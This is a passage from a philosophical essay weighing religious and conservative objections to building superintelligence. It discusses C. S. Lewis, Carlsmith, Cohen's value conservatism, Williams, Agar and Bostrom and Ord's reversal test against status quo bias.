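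Finally, he asks what would guide the Conditioners. Lewis thinks all the great civilisations share a basic morality, which he calls the Tao and finds in Confucian, Hindu, Greek, Jewish and Christian texts. Conditioners who regard morality as one more thing to manufacture can't appeal to the Tao when they choose which morality to give people. They will have only their impulses, which depend on heredity, digestion and chance, so Lewis concludes that the conquest of nature will end with nature ruling everybody.

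Lewis expected this to take many generations, but a superintelligence might make it much quicker. If one company's superintelligence taught most of the world's children, that company's values could spread further than any king's. In Lewis's account, children can also rebel because their parents grow old, but a superintelligence need not grow old. This is a strong reason to prevent any small group from shaping a superintelligence that everyone depends on, but a weaker reason never to build one, because people could build several or let each family decide what its children learn.

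A permanent ban has a similar problem, because the generation that imposed it would be deciding for all its successors whether they may have superintelligence. But the ban would not alter those successors' minds, so they could still change the law.

*The Abolition of Man* also discusses motives, in a passage that Heidelblog's *Did C. S. Lewis Warn Us About AI?* (2026) quotes. Lewis thought that wise people once tried to fit their souls to reality, while magicians and applied scientists both try to bend reality to their wishes. He says Marlowe's Faustus wants "gold and guns and girls" from his devils, not truth. Lewis's criticism resembles Sandel's secular objection to the drive to mastery. Lewis didn't oppose science, and he hoped for a kind that could explain things without explaining them away.

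*Of Caterpillars and Cocoons*, an article that applies Lewis to enhancement, opens with the podcaster Joe Rogan's "cocoon hypothesis", in which people are caterpillars from which a new technological being will emerge. Anyone who believed this might think it didn't matter what happened to people. Lewis's complaint is fair here, since a person's worth doesn't depend on what replaces them.

### Carlsmith's reply

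Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* (2024) takes up Lewis's argument because people make a similar accusation against AI safety researchers. Researchers who try to give AI the right values may seem to want too much control over the values that guide the future, as Lewis's Conditioners do.

Carlsmith argues that people without Lewis's kind of objective morality need not become tyrants. A mother's love has natural origins, and someone can know this and still be guided by love instead of a passing appetite. Our values also include tolerance, helpfulness and respect for people whose values differ from ours. Someone who shapes the future by values like these will try to leave others room to disagree.

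This is a good answer to Lewis's claim that the Conditioners would have only impulses to guide them, but not to his earlier claim that a few people would hold enormous power over everyone else. That would be true even if the Conditioners were kind. Still, refusing to shape an AI's values wouldn't solve that problem, because the AI would end up with some values anyway, and nobody would have chosen them carefully.

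Lewis offers a better test of when influence is tyrannical. He compares the old kind of teacher to a grown bird teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. If a superintelligence taught a girl to question what it told her, and she later rejected its politics, it would have treated her as the grown bird treats its young. People could deliberately build a superintelligence like that, and only those who wanted power would have a reason not to.

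### Whether cleverness resembles God

Some theologians doubt that superintelligence would improve on people even in principle. *"Superintelligence" as Caricature* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion, draws on the philosopher Robert Adams's ethics. In *Finite and Infinite Goods*, Adams held that things in the world are excellent by resembling God.

The paper starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" there to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Aristotle called this skill *deinotēs*, or cleverness, and it can serve bad ends as well as good ones. The paper classes cleverness as an "impure excellence", one bound up with a deficiency, so we can't properly attribute it to God. Presumably the deficiency is that only a being who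 lacks something has to plan how to get it. On this view, people who enhance their cleverness, digitally or biologically, become caricatures of God, with some divine features exaggerated at the expense of others.

This is a fair warning to people who admire intelligence above everything. It also explains why somebody might accept Bostrom's forecasts without seeing superintelligence as a higher form of life. But the argument concerns people who enhance themselves, and a separate machine wouldn't change anyone's likeness to God. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also covers more than cleverness, though the orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on a clever machine being good. And a machine that cured Alzheimer's disease would do a great deal of good even if there were nothing divine about its cleverness.

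### Whether sharing in creation is a reason to build

If a creator God made people in his image, making things might be part of their purpose. Leo's remark about innovation belongs to this tradition, and the evangelical signatories likewise see AI as a sign of God-given human creativity. J. R. R. Tolkien, a Catholic, used the idea in *The Silmarillion*, where Aulë, a spirit of craftsmanship, is impatient for pupils and secretly makes the dwarves. When God rebukes him, Aulë answers that he has only copied his maker, as a child does. He lifts his hammer to destroy the dwarves, and they flinch, because God has already accepted them and given them life.

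Aulë's wish to make things is innocent, and he shows his humility by being ready to give up what he has made, which few AI companies would be ready to do.

The idea of sharing in creation permits people to build but hardly obliges them to. A carpenter shares in creation when he makes a chair, but he needn't make every possible chair. Catholics believe that parents share in God's work by having children, yet they also honour nuns, who have none. Likewise, a civilisation that writes music, breeds roses and designs vaccines could decline to make superintelligent minds and still be creative.

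Makers may also take on duties to what they make. *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, in The New Atlantis, argues that if people create artificial life, or even a convincing imitation of it, they should neither dominate nor worship it. It compares the wish to dominate to a little girl smashing her doll because it is hers, and recommends stewardship, like a good farmer's care for his animals. But a farmer knows much more than his animals, and it would be hard to be the steward of something that knew more than we did.

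Charity gives believers a stronger reason to build superintelligence. Jesus told his followers to heal the sick, and in the parable of the talents a master condemns the servant who buried his master's money out of fear. If a superintelligence would safely cure children of leukaemia, a Christian would need a very good reason not to build it. So most of these writers have grounds to agree that forgoing a safe superintelligence would be a loss.

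Religious believers may disagree with Bostrom about how much is at stake in living 1,400 years on earth, since someone who expects eternal life with God won't think it is the greatest thing a person could gain or lose. But the same belief could also make the astronomical argument more urgent, since each extra person who came to exist could share in eternal life. Christians have rarely concluded that they must have as many children as possible, which suggests that they don't simply try to maximize the number of souls.

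### What remains for someone without the faith

People who don't believe in God can't accuse anyone of usurping his role, but they can keep the whole charge about wisdom, because an atheist can see as well as a rabbi that a golem may grow too tall for its maker to reach. They can also keep nearly all of Lewis's argument. He wrote that he was not trying to argue for God's existence, and his claims about power would be true without God. Even the Conditioners' lack of guidance worries nonreligious people, who also want the builders of a superintelligence to follow some standard besides their own wishes.

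The claim about limits loses more without religious belief. A believer may trust that God had a reason for a limit even when nobody can say what it is, though few would apply this to diseases such as malaria. Religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews, also do without some technologies that outsiders think harmless. Without trust in God's reasons, a person would have to ask what good each limit does. Needing other people can probably be defended this way. Dying at eighty is harder to defend, and Genesis itself describes much longer lives, such as Methuselah's 969 years.

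## Cohen, Williams and Agar: reasons to keep what already has value

Someone who doesn't believe that God set our limits may still think we should keep much of what we have because it is valuable and already here. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this idea in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), arguing for a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. This view, existing-value conservatism, is the most developed secular support for bioconservatism. Cohen wrote about statues, colleges and, briefly, human enhancement, but not about superintelligence.

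### Caring about a thing and caring about its value

If someone takes your ten-dollar note and gives you another, you have nothing to complain about, because money matters only for what it buys. Cohen thinks many other things are not interchangeable in this way. *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates his view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have carved a more beautiful statue of Eve, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its material. Cohen would oppose this, because it would treat *David* as a mere container for beauty.

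Cohen describes two kinds of reason for keeping a thing. Everyone has a reason to keep Michelangelo's *David* because it is a particular valuable thing. An old wedding dress matters because of the bride's history with it, so she may be the only person with a reason to keep it. Cohen thinks both kinds of reason apply to human nature. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to eliminate envy, partly because our faults belong to the package that makes us the creatures "we personally cherish".

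Other bioconservatives have to explain why evolution, which has no goal, should have produced the best kind of creature. Cohen avoids this problem because his argument doesn't depend on our nature being the best. On his view, if we had evolved differently, we would have had a reason to keep that other nature instead.

Pugh and colleagues suspect that much of our reluctance to replace a valuable thing comes from its history. If Michelangelo had finished Eve five minutes ago and then had a better idea, few people would mind if he started again. *David* seems irreplaceable partly because people have admired it for centuries. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who want to bring about the best outcome can accept many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. On that view, *David* is worth more than Eve,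 so they can justify keeping it without a special bias toward what already exists. But humanity also has a long history, so this explanation would still give us a reason to keep humanity.

### How much better a replacement has to be

Suppose *David* is worth 10 and Eve would be worth 11. Cohen would keep *David*. If Eve would be worth 100, he might accept the exchange, since he allows a large enough gain to outweigh the bias toward existing things. He thinks we should still regret what we lost. Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, states the rule more exactly: we should replace a thing only if the gain is greater than the extra value the thing has because it already exists. If that extra value is 3, the replacement has to be worth more than 13.

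Cohen didn't say how to find the extra value. A blogger reported in *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007) that Cohen told readers of an early draft not to expect him to weigh this reason against others.

Anna, who wants to save the river, can use Cohen's argument to tell the town that the river has extra value because it already exists. For superintelligence, the size of that extra value matters a great deal. If our present way of life is worth 10, with an extra 3 because it exists, and superintelligence would replace it with one worth 11, then forgoing superintelligence is no loss. But if the new way of life would be worth 100, forgoing it is an enormous loss. Bostrom's argument for longer lives is a reason to think the gain could be large. To resist it, Anna would have to give existing things a huge extra value, show that the benefits are smaller than he thinks, or deny that we can compare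 the two ways of life on one scale.

Cohen also thought justice always outweighs the bias towards keeping existing value. If justice requires ending extreme poverty and a safe superintelligence would end it, the bias is no reason to refuse to build one. Pugh and colleagues add that Cohen wanted to remove inequalities that come from bad luck, and that being born with less talent is bad luck. His own views may therefore favour genetic enhancement for some people.

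### Nebel's defence

In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests, but customers were angry and the company brought the old drink back. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that a preference for the status quo, which economists usually treat as a mistake, is sometimes fully rational.

Nebel doesn't think we have reason to keep something merely because it is current practice. He imagines a genie who offers to switch British drivers to the right-hand side of the road, without accidents or expense. Parliament would have little reason to refuse, because nothing valuable would disappear. But in the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Job has reason to regret the loss of his first children, however wonderful the new ones are. If Cohen is right that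 we have a reason to preserve valuable things, we can rationally prefer the present state when changing it would destroy them.

Some people think preferences are irrational only if they are uninformed or arbitrary. Nebel argues that, on this view too, it isn't irrational to prefer what already exists. People can know all the facts and still have this preference. Nor is "now" a more arbitrary category than "me", and people don't generally think it irrational to care especially about what happens to themselves.

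Nebel thinks his argument only partly answers the reversal test, Bostrom and Ord's check for bias, because a reason to keep something may be weaker than the reasons to change it. He also warns that people may use Cohen's principle as a rationalisation, and thinks that preventing injustice and harm usually matters more than preserving valuable things. Bostrom expects the main benefit of superintelligence to be that far fewer people would fall ill and die, so Nebel's version of the principle would rarely justify refusing a safe superintelligence.

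### Replacing and adding

Cohen objects to replacing valuable things, not to adding new ones. If Michelangelo has enough material for both statues, he can carve Eve and leave *David* alone. A superintelligence that designed vaccines in a data centre would likewise add something without replacing anything, so Cohen's view would give us no reason not to build it. His view gives us a reason against building a superintelligence only where it would displace human lives or practices.

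Pugh and colleagues use Cohen's example of All Souls, the Oxford college where he worked, to decide which changes displace something. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain *what* it is, though not exactly *as* it is. Installing electricity didn't turn it into a different college, but a glass tower in the main quad would spoil it, even if it were built very slowly. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects a thing's form, function and history. A superintelligence that helped judges find old cases might be like the electricity, while one that replaced the judges would be more like the tower.

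Practices can also die out without anyone destroying them. If teenagers would rather make music with a machine, the village choir may run out of singers. Bader notes that Cohen sometimes wants us to actively preserve valuable things, not just leave them alone, so a conservative has a reason to help the choir. But a village could do that by paying for a choirmaster, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than forgoing superintelligence.

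Cohen's principle can also be a reason to build superintelligence, because human lives already exist and have value, and ageing destroys them. Pugh and colleagues imagine Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting what he hadn't done. Edward takes a drug that gives him thirty more years without ageing. They argue that he is conserving something, much as a mason does by replacing worn stone. If a safe superintelligence were the quickest way to keep living people alive, Cohen's principle would support building it.

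Cohen's view is most useful against a plan to let humanity die out and leave the world to superior digital minds. Even if those minds would be somewhat more valuable than we are, Cohen would think it wrong to treat human beings as containers of value that could be replaced with better ones.

### Williams on being human

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted the word "prejudice" for favouring our own species, and defended doing so. He thought human beings have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, but that they matter to us and this needs no further justification. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking what makes humans valuable. Williams also imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought "Which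 side are you on?" was the right question to ask a human being who agreed with them.

One could ask the same question of anyone who would welcome humanity's replacement by a superintelligence because it is cleverer. But Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, doubt that Williams has shown how a prejudice in favour of humans differs from racism. He thought that racists who reflect on their prejudice look for further reasons, such as claims about other races, whereas "he's a human being" is a reason by itself. They reply that a racist could equally well treat race as a basic reason. A superintelligence could also ask us to justify our preference for humans, which they suggest we have never had to do because nobody outside our species could ask us to.

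They also change the example so that the human beings in the building are permanently unconscious. We then feel much less pressure to save them, which suggests that we value being a person, with a mind and a life to lead, more than belonging to the species.

They think a milder partiality is easier to defend. People can reasonably favour their own country if its members have done good things together, and human beings share a history that produced science, art and much else. If only one person could escape a fire, we could therefore choose a human being over a friendly extraterrestrial. We could even save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, "at least up to a point".

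On this view, people may refuse to create their own superior successors, since beings who never exist lose nothing. But favouring humans is no reason to refuse something that would help them. A mother who puts her children first still wants the best doctor for them, even one cleverer than anyone in the family.

### Agar on losing what we care about

*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (Davies 2016) examines the philosopher Nicholas Agar's argument against radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human abilities. Agar uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless "pod people" who are content and don't miss their emotions. He thinks it would be a mistake for a human being to become one, even if she knew she would be glad afterwards, because she has to decide based on what she values now.

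His main example is love. If a woman became vastly more intelligent and her husband didn't, she might come to relate to him as an adult relates to a child. If both became vastly more intelligent, their interests might diverge.

Davies thinks Agar is too pessimistic. A couple who love music would probably still love it after enhancement, even if they preferred pieces we couldn't follow, and very clever people still enjoy food, sex and travel. Davies concludes that the risk to our relationships is a reason to hesitate but doesn't rule out enhancement. He adds that more radical enhancements are likely to have larger benefits.

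Agar also answers Bostrom's comparison between us and children. He agrees that growing up is worthwhile even though children lose something by it, because it leads to a settled adulthood. But he argues that people who kept enhancing themselves would never settle. Davies compares this to an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. You could walk forever and never enjoy it, but you could also pick a spot and sit down.

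A superintelligence would have these effects only if people used it to enhance themselves, and a society could restrict such enhancement without giving up the superintelligence.

Agar argues that people who stopped ageing would avoid ordinary risks because they would have so much more to lose. If a drive to the cinema carries a one-in-ten-million chance of death, it shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about two minutes. For someone with 1,400 years left, the loss is about 74 minutes, which is a lot to give up for a film. Davies answers that hardly anyone calculates like this and that the tiny chance of an accident would feel as remote as before.

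### Enhancing people to keep things as they are

Some philosophers have turned conservatism into an argument for enhancement. *Bioconservatism, bioenhancement and backfiring* describes one version, aimed at political conservatives who believe that people are selfish and impulsive and that moral education won't change them much. If these conservatives are right, the argument goes, they should welcome a drug that would make people less selfish and impulsive.

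Another version starts from Cohen's principle. Machines already threaten things we value, such as skilled work, government that citizens can understand, and the satisfaction of doing something difficult ourselves. A hospital, for example, might plan to replace its surgeons with robots that are more precise and never tire. It could instead give the surgeons drugs that steady their hands and improve their concentration. Patients would get better care, and the surgeons would keep the work that gives their lives meaning. Defenders of this argument doubt that conservatives would succeed by simply opposing the robots, because automation is so deeply built into business and government.

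The argument works best when machines are only a little better than us. To keep up with a superintelligence, a surgeon would need a mind so different from ours that Agar's objection would apply, and enhancement would destroy much of what it was supposed to save. Forgoing superintelligence would then look like the more conservative choice. But a conservative also has to count patients' lives, which already have value, and some patients would die without a superintelligence to operate on them.

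### After a superintelligence exists

Cohen's bias would also protect a superintelligence once people had one and valued it. Suppose again that life without one is worth 10, plus 3 because it already exists, and that life with one would be worth 12. Conservatives should refuse to build it, since 12 is less than 13. But if somebody builds it anyway, the new way of life gains its own extra 3 and is worth 15. Conservatives should then refuse to go back. They should also refuse to switch to something worth 14, though they should have accepted it at the start. Bader raises this problem about replacements in general, and thinks Cohen would do better to say that existing things have a status we must respect, rather than extra value.

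He also notes that Cohen extended the bias to things that will exist whatever we do. So anyone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable can't use the bias to show that its arrival is regrettable.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds a similar difficulty. If All Souls started hosting children's birthday parties and became a Christian rock record label, Cohen's principle would give us some reason to protect the new All Souls and none to restore the old one. Nebel suggests instead that we should preserve things for their own sake, when lasting longer would be good for them. This view could give us a reason to restore a way of life that superintelligence had displaced. It would also protect the superintelligence, but only if the superintelligence was worth caring about for its own sake.

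Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that our reason to preserve things comes from our attachments to them, which are painful to break. If that is right, people who grew up without superintelligence have a reason to keep their way of life, but any of their grandchildren who grew up with it would have the same kind of reason to keep it.

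## Is attachment to the present human condition a bias?

Cohen thought people could reasonably prefer valuable things they already have to better replacements. But people may also prefer the present state of affairs merely because it already exists, which is status quo bias. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) argue that this bias may explain much of the opposition to human enhancement and propose two tests for it. If they are right, some people who never want superintelligence built may share this bias.

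### Experiments on status quo bias

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), two economists gave 486 students a questionnaire about everyday choices. One question asked them to invest an inheritance. Some students read that they had inherited cash and chose among four investments. Others read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students chose an investment more often when they already held it.

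Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrated the size of status quo bias with a hypothetical election. Their results imply that if two candidates would otherwise split the vote evenly, the incumbent would get 59%. With four equally popular candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% instead of 25%. The bias was weaker when the students in their experiments had strong preferences. Afterwards, most of the students accepted that the bias existed but doubted that they had it themselves.

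Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online, putting two of them to 311 people and later all four to another 316. They found the bias in three of the four. It was strongest when participants had to divide a road-safety budget, where the odds of choosing a given split were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current policy. They found little or no bias in the choice of colour for a new car. Changing the colour is easy, whereas changing jobs, another of the questions, may mean moving house and working for a worse boss. So some of what looks like bias may be sensible caution about drawbacks that the question left out.

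Real customers behave in a similar way. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of Californian electricity users, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% wanted to pay more for the reliable kind. A family used to power cuts may already own a generator, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

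People also judge technology by whether they remember life without it. *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022) reports four studies with 2,454 adults in total. In one, participants read about aerogel, an obscure ultralight material. Some were told it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others 15 years after. Participants thought aerogel was better for society if they believed it was older than they were.

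These experiments are good evidence that people favour what they are used to, but weaker evidence that people are being irrational, as Bostrom and Ord admit. They don't show that any particular opinion about enhancement or AI is biased.

### The reversal test

The reversal test is meant to find status quo bias in particular opinions. It applies when people think that changing some quantity would have bad consequences overall. If they also think that changing it in the opposite direction would be bad overall, they have to explain why "our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias.

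Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a safe way of making everyone more intelligent. Opponents worry that cleverer people would be more easily bored, or would invent worse weapons. But hardly any of them would want to make everyone slightly less intelligent. They must therefore think our present intelligence is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse.

It would be a remarkable coincidence if no small change could improve the present human condition. If you are dropped at random on a hilly path, the ground will almost always rise in one direction, because a path has few peaks. Someone who says you have landed exactly on a peak should be able to say why.

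The test also helps expose weak arguments. The bioethicist Søren Holm doubted that greater intelligence would benefit anyone if everyone had it, since it would no longer give anyone an advantage over others. But if intelligence benefited people only by giving them an advantage over others, making everyone less intelligent would do no harm, and few people believe that.

The President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to itself. In *Beyond Therapy*, it worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and asked whether people had already gone too far by adding thirty years to American life expectancy in a century. It said it would not favour reducing the average lifespan, but did not pursue the question. It also denied that the present lifespan is ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if both shorter and longer lives would be worse, the Council needs to explain why. The same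 challenge applies to Fukuyama, who fears that long lives would slow political change. Politics might change faster if people died at sixty, but that would be a poor reason to favour shorter lives.

Some people pass the test. Sandel seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he would welcome their having less. Others can justify keeping things as they are. If everyone could safely become four inches taller, we might reasonably refuse, because we have designed our clothes, cars and doorways for people of our present height.

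### Four answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways in which an opponent of greater intelligence might explain why we should stay where we are.

Evolution might already have brought human traits close to their best values. This is plausible for the size of the heart, since people with hearts too large or too small for their bodies would have left fewer descendants. But our circumstances have changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce but harms them now. In the past, a larger brain needed extra food that people often didn't have, and a larger head made birth more dangerous. Evolution also favours whatever produces descendants, which isn't always what makes our lives go well.

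The difficulty of making a change might also outweigh its benefits. For example, the United States might be better off with metric units and still be right not to switch. Similarly, cleverer children would need new lessons and might find their parents slow. But people would go through such difficulties only once, and the benefits would last.

A third answer is that the change is too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that it could bring unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained relatives, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen poetry or medicine. Greater intelligence might also protect people from other dangers, such as pandemics.

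The last answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view we have no general reason to create cleverer people, and someone whose mind changed enough might become a different person, which could be bad for the original one. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would choose to become a little less intelligent, for instance by eating lead paint, so we need a reason to think becoming a little more intelligent would not be good for us. They accept that very large changes are harder to judge, but note that growing up changes children enormously and we don't think it is bad for them.

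### The double reversal test

The second test is meant to take all four answers into account at once. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the loss. Most people would want the therapy.

Years later the poison is about to disappear. As their brains recover, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. They could prevent this by pouring more poison into the water, but that would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if it is good to let people become more intelligent this way, it is also good to raise their intelligence in a world where nobody was poisoned.

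The double reversal test is for people who think that raising and lowering a quantity would both be bad. They consider whether we should intervene to keep the quantity where it is if a natural cause were about to change it, and whether we should undo the intervention if that cause later went away. If we should intervene and should not undo it, we have a strong but not conclusive reason to think the intervention would have been good even without the natural cause.

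The example works because people can preserve the status quo either by keeping their intelligence at its present level or by leaving things alone. Usually leaving things alone also keeps intelligence at its present level. But when the poison fades, leaving things alone would let intelligence rise, so someone attached to the present level would have to favour adding more poison.

### Raising the highest intelligence available

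The reversal test requires a quantity that people could raise or lower. For superintelligence, a natural choice is the highest level of intelligence available to a civilisation, whether in people or machines. Most opponents of superintelligence wouldn't want to lower this level. They don't want to lose the best mathematicians, and many hope that narrower AI will cure diseases. They seem to believe that the best level is the present one or slightly above it.

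The level of AI capability has also been rising quickly. Someone who thought AI was capable enough in 2020, and thinks the same of today's far more capable AI, may simply favor whatever level currently exists. But they may also have learned that systems they once feared did less harm than they expected, which is a good reason to change their mind.

Some opponents of superintelligence would prefer AI to be less capable than it is now. Sanders and Casar's proposed bill to ban superintelligence defines the term so broadly that it arguably covers some existing models, and a supporter willing to give those up passes the reversal test. People who worry about inequality may pass too. Bostrom and Ord ask those who oppose enhancement for the rich whether the world would be better if rich people had slight brain damage. The equivalent question for AI is whether the world would be better if the richest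 companies had weaker models, and many people would say yes.

Dev, the engineer who feared that the dam would burst, has a simpler answer. He opposes superintelligence because it might kill everyone, and he can accept that a more capable but equally safe AI would be better than what we have. The test is strongest against Anna, who thinks that even a safe superintelligence would leave the world no better.

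Anna can reply that the level of the best human minds is not arbitrary, because people have to make the important decisions themselves as long as nothing is more intelligent than they are. Once machines pass that level, people might become spectators. The value of greater intelligence could therefore rise until machines match the best people and then fall sharply. It is no coincidence that we live close to this point, because people began to argue seriously about superintelligence when they thought it was near.

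This reply meets the challenge, but it doesn't settle who is right. Anna still has to show that people would become spectators even if they kept control, and that the cures and longer lives wouldn't make up for it.

### People born beside a superintelligence

Another way to reverse the question is to imagine people who grew up relying on a benign superintelligence that had cured most diseases. They would almost certainly not vote to abolish it, and they might be as puzzled by our reluctance to build one as we would be by somebody who wanted to abolish antibiotics.

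The opinion of people born after a superintelligence was built would carry some weight, because they would know what life with it was like and we don't. But they would have the same bias. If Smiley and Fisher are right, they would approve of the superintelligence partly because it was older than they were. They might also have trouble picturing what they had lost, just as we can't easily picture what we would gain. For example, people who have never had to make hard decisions may not miss making them.

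Abolishing a superintelligence is also not equivalent to never having built one. Patients who depended on its medicines would die, and people might no longer remember how to run a hospital without it. So people could have good reasons to keep a superintelligence even if they would have been better off never building it, just as a town built around a motorway may have to keep the motorway.

### Where the tests stop working

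A local optimum is a state that is better than nearby states, so it tells us little about large changes. If we don't want to cool a room that is at 18 degrees, we might be glad to warm it by two degrees, but it doesn't follow that we should heat it to 60. The reversal test might show that somewhat more capable AI would be an improvement without showing that superintelligence would be. Bostrom and Ord accept in a footnote that the test is less conclusive about very large changes.

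They also imagine repeating the double test, with one poisoning after another, until people are far more intelligent than we are. They ask at what point we ought to refuse the therapy or preserve the damage. But small steps can add up to a bad result. We can welcome each degree of warmth up to 22 and refuse the next, and Anna can likewise refuse the step at which people stop making their own decisions.

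A superintelligence would also be a new agent, not just more of something we already have. Wanting more of an ability ourselves is no reason to create another agent that has it. Suppose we apply the test to the number of agents on Earth that are far more capable than people. That number is now zero, so we can't ask opponents whether they would lower it. Zero is often the best number of something, so by this measure Anna doesn't have to explain why the present number happens to be the best. But a supporter of superintelligence could equally well choose the number of diseases we can cure, which we would all like to raise. The result of the test therefore depends on which quantity we choose, and people on each side will think that theirs is the one that matters.

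The double test has another problem. Suppose an accidental poisoning slowly dulls everybody's mind, and people build a machine to do the thinking they can no longer do. The table compares this with the gene therapy and sets the ability of the best human minds before the poisoning at 100.

| Stage | Best minds, with gene therapy | Best mind available, with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Before the poison | 100 | 100 |
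| Poisoned, no remedy | 90 | 90 |
| Poisoned, with the remedy | 100 | 100 (the machine) |
| After the poison fades | 110 | 100 (people and machine) |

The therapy adds to people's abilities, so they are more capable than before once they recover. A machine that only makes up for the loss is as capable as the recovered people, so the highest intelligence available is no greater than it was at the start. The example gives us a reason to keep a useful machine, but that machine is not a superintelligence.

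We could change the story so that the only machine people know how to build is a superintelligence. They build it in desperation, it turns out to be kind, and then their minds recover. If they wouldn't switch it off, the test implies that building it would have been good even without the poison. But by then they would have years of evidence that it was safe, which we don't have. Even if it is safe, Anna can say that the emergency had already destroyed what she wanted to protect. If a drought forced a town to flood its valley, draining the lake after the rains returned would not bring back the meadows, so she could want to keep the lake and still wish that nobody had needed to make it.

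Both tests also concern only consequences. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are moral constraints, so the tests don't apply to Ben's objection to the dam, which is based on a promise. The tests can still check predictions that people use to support a constraint. For example, Habermas objected to the power that parents would have over children they designed. Anyone who thinks the harm comes from the amount of power can ask whether parents should have less power than they have now.

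### Clarke, Nordmann and Weidemann

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, the philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors suppose, that they should be clearer about the burden of proof it imposes, and that they overlooked a way to meet it. The burden shouldn't be too heavy, because nobody could prove that the present is better than every alternative. But a person who opposes a change needs some reason to expect that it would do more harm than good.

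Clarke also doubts the story about *Australopithecus*. Greater intelligence would have had the benefit of helping the tribe to live longer. But he cites evidence that people who live simply in pre-industrial societies are at least as happy as people in industrial ones, so he sees no good reason to think the tribe would have become happier. This is a fair warning against assuming that a superintelligence would make us happy. It does less to weaken the case for longer lives, and few people who have enjoyed novels or benefited from anaesthetics would choose to live as the tribe did.

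He also doubts that cleverer people would be less selfish or less partial to their own group, and he doesn't expect biology to cure these faults. Even if a superintelligence didn't have them, the people who owned it could still be selfish and favour their own group.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more hostile criticism in 2007. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence before they could expect anyone to act. Nordmann thought that Bostrom and Ord had reversed this burden of proof, so that people who didn't want to prepare for a speculative future had to justify themselves. He compared Bostrom and Ord to creationists who demand equal treatment for their doctrine because biologists can't prove evolution beyond all doubt.

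Clarke replies that the comparison fails because evolution has overwhelming evidence behind it and opposition to enhancement doesn't. Nordmann's complaint about speculation has also become less convincing in the case of AI. One of his examples was Bostrom's advice to take seriously the possibility of intelligent machines within fifty years, and AI systems already prove new theorems. Still, Nordmann was right that people who propose to change everyone's life should have to make a case for it. The reversal test doesn't make that case for them, since it can show that a reason for refusing is bad without giving a good reason to go ahead.

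Nordmann also objected to treating a human being as a set of quantities that engineers could improve one at a time. He thought this forced a false choice between believing that human nature is already perfect and endorsing enhancement. His criticism is too harsh on the test, which lets people answer in several ways, including by pointing to risks and drawbacks. But it is a good objection to treating intelligence as a quantity that can be raised on its own. Fukuyama thought that jealousy and love depend on each other, and if our good qualities are connected in this way, we can't judge a change in one of them by assuming the others stay the same.

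Christian Weidemann, who wrote about the burden of proof in the ethics of nanotechnology, and Nordmann both criticised the double test. Nordmann thought it showed even more clearly that Bostrom and Ord ignored approaches to ethics based on neither consequences nor rules, such as those on which people are shaped by their history. A defender of the test could answer that people who take such approaches still have to decide whether to put more poison in the water. The double test has had little influence, and Clarke knew of no philosopher who had used it in published work.

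### A bias towards the new

Supporters of superintelligence could be biased too. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives coffee, which some countries once banned, as an example of how people come to accept what they first opposed. But it also warns that supporters of enhancement may be too optimistic.

There is some evidence that novelty attracts people. In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 272 adults to choose between pairs of products by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of the top corners. For example, people choosing an ordinary car over a self-driving one tended to drift towards the self-driving car on the way, more than people making the opposite choice drifted towards the ordinary car. But when people chose between a carriage and a car, the mouse drifted towards the carriage. People seem to be drawn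 to whatever is unusual. This is better evidence of curiosity than of a belief that new things are better, and mouse movements are weak evidence of how people judge changes to civilisation.

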